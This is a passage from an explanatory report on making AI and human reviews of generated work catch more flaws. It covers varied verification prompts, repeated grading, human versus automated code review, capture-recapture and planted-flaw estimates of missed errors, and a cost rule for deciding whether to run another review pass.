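Song didn't track which errors each review found, which is the main gap for a team that wants to combine reviews. Two reviews with the same recall could find the same errors or entirely different ones. In an anecdote from Song's own paper, one fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, and a later one that concentrated on the references found ten more, including seven entries with wrong or invented author names. The later session's narrower task may explain its result better than the fresh start does.

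### Different instructions

The evidence for changing the instructions is stronger. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) noticed that small models often accepted a flawed proof because they repeated its bad reasoning or filled in a missing step without saying so. They had an AI agent search for prompts to prevent this, using 140 flawed olympiad-level proofs and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

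The search produced 12 prompts. One had the model look for conclusions that don't follow from their premises, and another had it look for counterexamples to each lemma. A third had the model repair the proof, then reject it if it needed real repairs, which made use of the model's habit of filling gaps. Together the prompts exposed all but 3 of the 140 errors (all but 5, according to the paper's introduction). The strictest prompt alone exposed 108.

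This result is optimistic because the agent chose the prompts using the same proofs. Also, GPT-5 Mini identified the errors that counted as correct, and the researchers inspected only 15 of its 140 descriptions. The prompts worked unevenly on other models. GPT-OSS-20B reported errors in 137 of the proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90, and about 85% of those errors matched the ones GPT-5 Mini had identified.

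The prompts also raised many false alarms, and one rejected 37.3% of sound proofs. If 12 independent checks each wrongly rejected only 10% of sound proofs, 72% of sound proofs would get at least one objection. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of prompts to decide whether to accept a proof. They run a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accept the proof if at least 8 of the 12 answers are favourable. With this set, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones. A threshold like this is useful when nobody will check the objections, but if a team can check them, the threshold would make it miss real flaws that only a few prompts expose.

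Varied prompts outperformed 12 runs of the best single prompt, the most relevant comparison here. Combining all the instructions in one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt, so the benefit seems to depend on giving the model separate tasks.

Repetition alone did little in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 solutions that experts graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53.

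Taking the most common of 16 grades improved agreement by only about 5% on average over a single grade, and mainly made the grades steadier. The models ran on settings that gave nearly the same answer each time, which limits what repetition can add. Some models did better when asked to argue for each possible grade and then judge those arguments over 16 rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from 0.46 with the best majority vote to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66. The study measured grades, so a model could get credit for the right deduction without finding the right error.

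### Different reading orders

No study described here tests whether reviewers find more flaws together when they read in different orders, but Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on code allows a rough estimate. Reviewers found the corner-case flaw 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% when it was in the last. If two independent reviewers both read that file last, at least one would find the flaw about 59% of the time. If one read it first and the other last, at least one would find it about 75% of the time.

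If both reviewers read the flawed section first, they find the flaw 85% of the time, so using opposite orders catches more flaws at the end but fewer at the beginning. Averaged over both positions, the gain is only about three percentage points. Reading a proof backwards may make the argument impossible to follow, so it makes more sense for one reviewer to start with the final third and look up earlier results as needed.

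### People and automated reviewers

A person may be the most useful addition to a set of automated reviews, because people's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' do. By Kohli's measure, the human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges, while models with the measured correlation could not exceed the equivalent of 2.6, however many were used. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the annotators' majority defined the right answer.

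OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early model trained to help people find bugs in ChatGPT's code. Automated review has since become routine at some companies. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems now produce more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's reviewer checks every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The reviewer works much better with access to the whole repository than with only the changed lines.

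Positive reactions show that developers value the comments they see, but don't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed. OpenAI's reviewer and the system that writes the code also belong to the same model, Codex, so they may share blind spots. Uber, whose reviewer checks every commit, aims for a usefulness rate above 75% and separately measures recall on a set of commits with known issues.

Developers may rely too much on an automated reviewer, a risk that Trębacz also names. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 professional developers. Those who started from an AI-written review focused on the places it mentioned instead of searching elsewhere, and they found no more of the serious issues than those who started without one. A person who starts from the AI's list is therefore not an independent second reviewer, and a deep flaw that the AI missed may get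 even less attention.

Developers may still prefer to work this way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One tool gave a review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They also worried about false alarms and trust.

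A sensible compromise is for the person to read first and see the AI's objections afterwards. In Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues' test of fact-checking, specialists became much more accurate when they compared their own labels with an AI checker's evidence. The AI can then raise points the person didn't consider. In *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers with varied instructions found many issues that people had not raised, especially in lightly reviewed code, but they missed half of the issues people had raised, so they could not replace the human reviewers.

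Human attention may already be declining. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for other pull requests. This is an indirect measure of attention, since comments per line also fall when changes are longer.

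False alarms use up some of the remaining attention. Suppose checking one objection takes ten minutes. A reviewer with 75% precision raises 16 objections for every 12 real flaws it finds, and the four false alarms take 40 minutes to check. GPT-4o's precision on financial reasoning errors is 28%. At that precision, the same 12 flaws come with about 31 false alarms, which take more than five hours to check.

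### Estimating the remaining flaws from overlap

Two reviewers who work separately can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many flaws neither has found. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all flaws, the 10 on that list imply a total of 20:

N = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

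Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so about 4 remain. Biologists use this method, *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again.

The estimate is too low when some flaws are hard for everyone to find, because the overlap then consists mostly of easy ones. In the earlier example with 15 easy and 15 hard flaws, each reviewer finds 9 on average, and about 4.6 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 18, although there are 30. Together the two reviewers have found about 13, so they would expect 4 or 5 more, but nearly 17 remain.

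Making the reviews different can cause the opposite error. If one reviewer checks only figures and the other only logic, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. If nothing overlaps, the formula gives no estimate. The method works best with two reviewers who have the same instructions but no contact with each other.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested such estimates of the number of defects on eight versions of software requirements documents, each 16 to 27 pages long with 15 to 29 known defects. Software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents separately, and the researchers combined their results into teams of different sizes. With two inspectors, three of the estimators had median errors of −36%, −45% and −52%. With three, the same estimators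 were still 28% to 34% too low.

Errors of this size make the estimate of remaining defects almost useless. If a document has 29 defects, an estimate of the total that is 45% too low would be about 16. Two inspectors who have already found 14 would conclude that 2 remain, when 15 actually do.

Briand and colleagues judged none of the methods accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. For four or more, they recommended the *jackknife*, which allows for some flaws being harder to find than others. Its simplest form multiplies the number of flaws that only one reviewer found by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of reviewers, and adds the result to the number of distinct flaws found. If four reviewers find 20 distinct flaws and 8 of those appear on only one list, the estimated total is 20 + 8 × 3/4 = 26. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most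 evaluations made the same recommendation.

Past results can help correct an estimate, as Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. But Briand and colleagues found that multiplying two-inspector estimates by a fixed correction made their variance two to four times as large. The direction of the error also varies. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used documents from a student project with naturally occurring defects, and its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, though they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

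These studies used human inspectors. Four runs of one judge are less independent than four people, and models' shared errors suggest the estimates would be even lower with AI judges.

### Estimating from planted flaws and from judgment

Planting flaws gives a second way to estimate how many were missed, and it needs only one reviewer. Suppose the reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, or 60%, and also finds 9 natural ones. If recall is the same for both kinds, there are 9 / 0.6 = 15 natural flaws, and the reviewer missed 6.

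This estimate is too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the natural ones, as they often are. If the reviewer finds only 40% of the natural flaws, there are about 22 in total, and 13 or 14 remain. The estimate is also imprecise because the 95% Wilson interval for 12 out of 20 runs from 39% to 78%, which alone would put the number remaining between about 3 and 14.

Separate estimates for each third of the output or each type of flaw would remove some of the bias in both methods, because they would no longer mix places where recall is high with places where it is low. A single output rarely contains enough flaws for this, but a team could combine results from several similar outputs.

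Reviewers can also estimate what share of the flaws they have found. If a reviewer has found 15 and thinks that is 75%, the estimate implies that 5 remain. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich asked 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom to make this estimate after inspecting code with a checklist (*The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, 1999). The median error in the implied number of defects was zero. Decisions based on these estimates were consistently better than never inspecting again, though that is a low standard.

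A median of zero means that the guesses were too high about as often as too low, but one person's guess can still be far off. Most participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment did not notice that position had affected their reviews, so people may judge their overall recall better than their recall at the end.

### When another pass is worth its cost

Some companies inspect a document again when the first inspection finds unusually many or unusually few defects. El Emam and colleagues point out that this works only if documents vary less than inspections do, because a low count may mean either a good document or a careless inspection. A better rule compares the likely benefit of another pass with its cost. Run the pass if

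R × q × L > C

- *R* is the estimated number of flaws that remain.
- *q* is the chance that the next pass finds any given one of them.
- *L* is the cost of missing a flaw.
- *C* is the cost of the pass, including the time people spend on false alarms.

The reviewer's original recall overestimates q because the earlier passes have removed most of the easy flaws. Planted flaws give a better estimate. If the earlier passes missed 8 of 20 planted flaws and a trial of the proposed pass finds one of those 8, q is roughly 12%. A pass with new instructions or a new reviewer may have a higher q than another run of the same judge, which can justify a higher cost.

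Suppose 4 flaws remain, q is 10%, and a missed flaw costs $3,000. The expected benefit of another pass is 4 × 0.1 × $3,000 = $1,200. The judge costs $5 to run, and a person paid $80 an hour needs two and a half hours to check its objections. The total cost is $205, so the pass is worth running.

Since the estimate of R is probably too low, the team should repeat the calculation with a higher number. If 16 flaws remain, the benefit is $4,800 and the decision is the same. But if a missed flaw costs only $200, the benefit is $80 with 4 flaws left and $320 with 16, so the decision depends on an estimate that is not very reliable. The team could then improve the estimate, or run the pass anyway if it would rather lose $125 than risk missing many flaws.

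One confirmed flaw may be enough to reject a whole proof. The benefit then depends on the chance of finding at least one flaw, so the team should replace R × q with 1 − (1 − q)^R and use the loss from relying on a bad proof as L. With 4 flaws left and a q of 10%, that chance is 34%.

The team also needs to check that the author has repaired a flaw before leaving it out of R. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that closing a comment thread doesn't show that anyone fixed the problem. It cites the company Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but that figure alone doesn't show how many defects they fixed. A repair can also introduce a new flaw, so someone should review the changed passages and whatever depends on them.

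If the team has checked only some of the claims, it can estimate the error rate in the rest. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the rate among unchecked items as

π(1 − r) / (1 − b)

where π is the overall error rate, r is the share of all errors that fall among the checked items, and b is the share of items checked. Suppose 5% of 1,000 claims are wrong, and the 200 that the team checks include 60% of the errors. The error rate among the other 800 is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 2.5%, or 20 wrong claims. If the checker overlooks some errors among the 200, those remain as well.

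The rule shows when another pass would cost more than it saves, but the output may still be too risky to use. With 4 flaws left at $3,000 each, the expected loss is $12,000. If using the report is worth only $10,000, the team should reject it or have it rewritten, even if further review isn't worth the cost.
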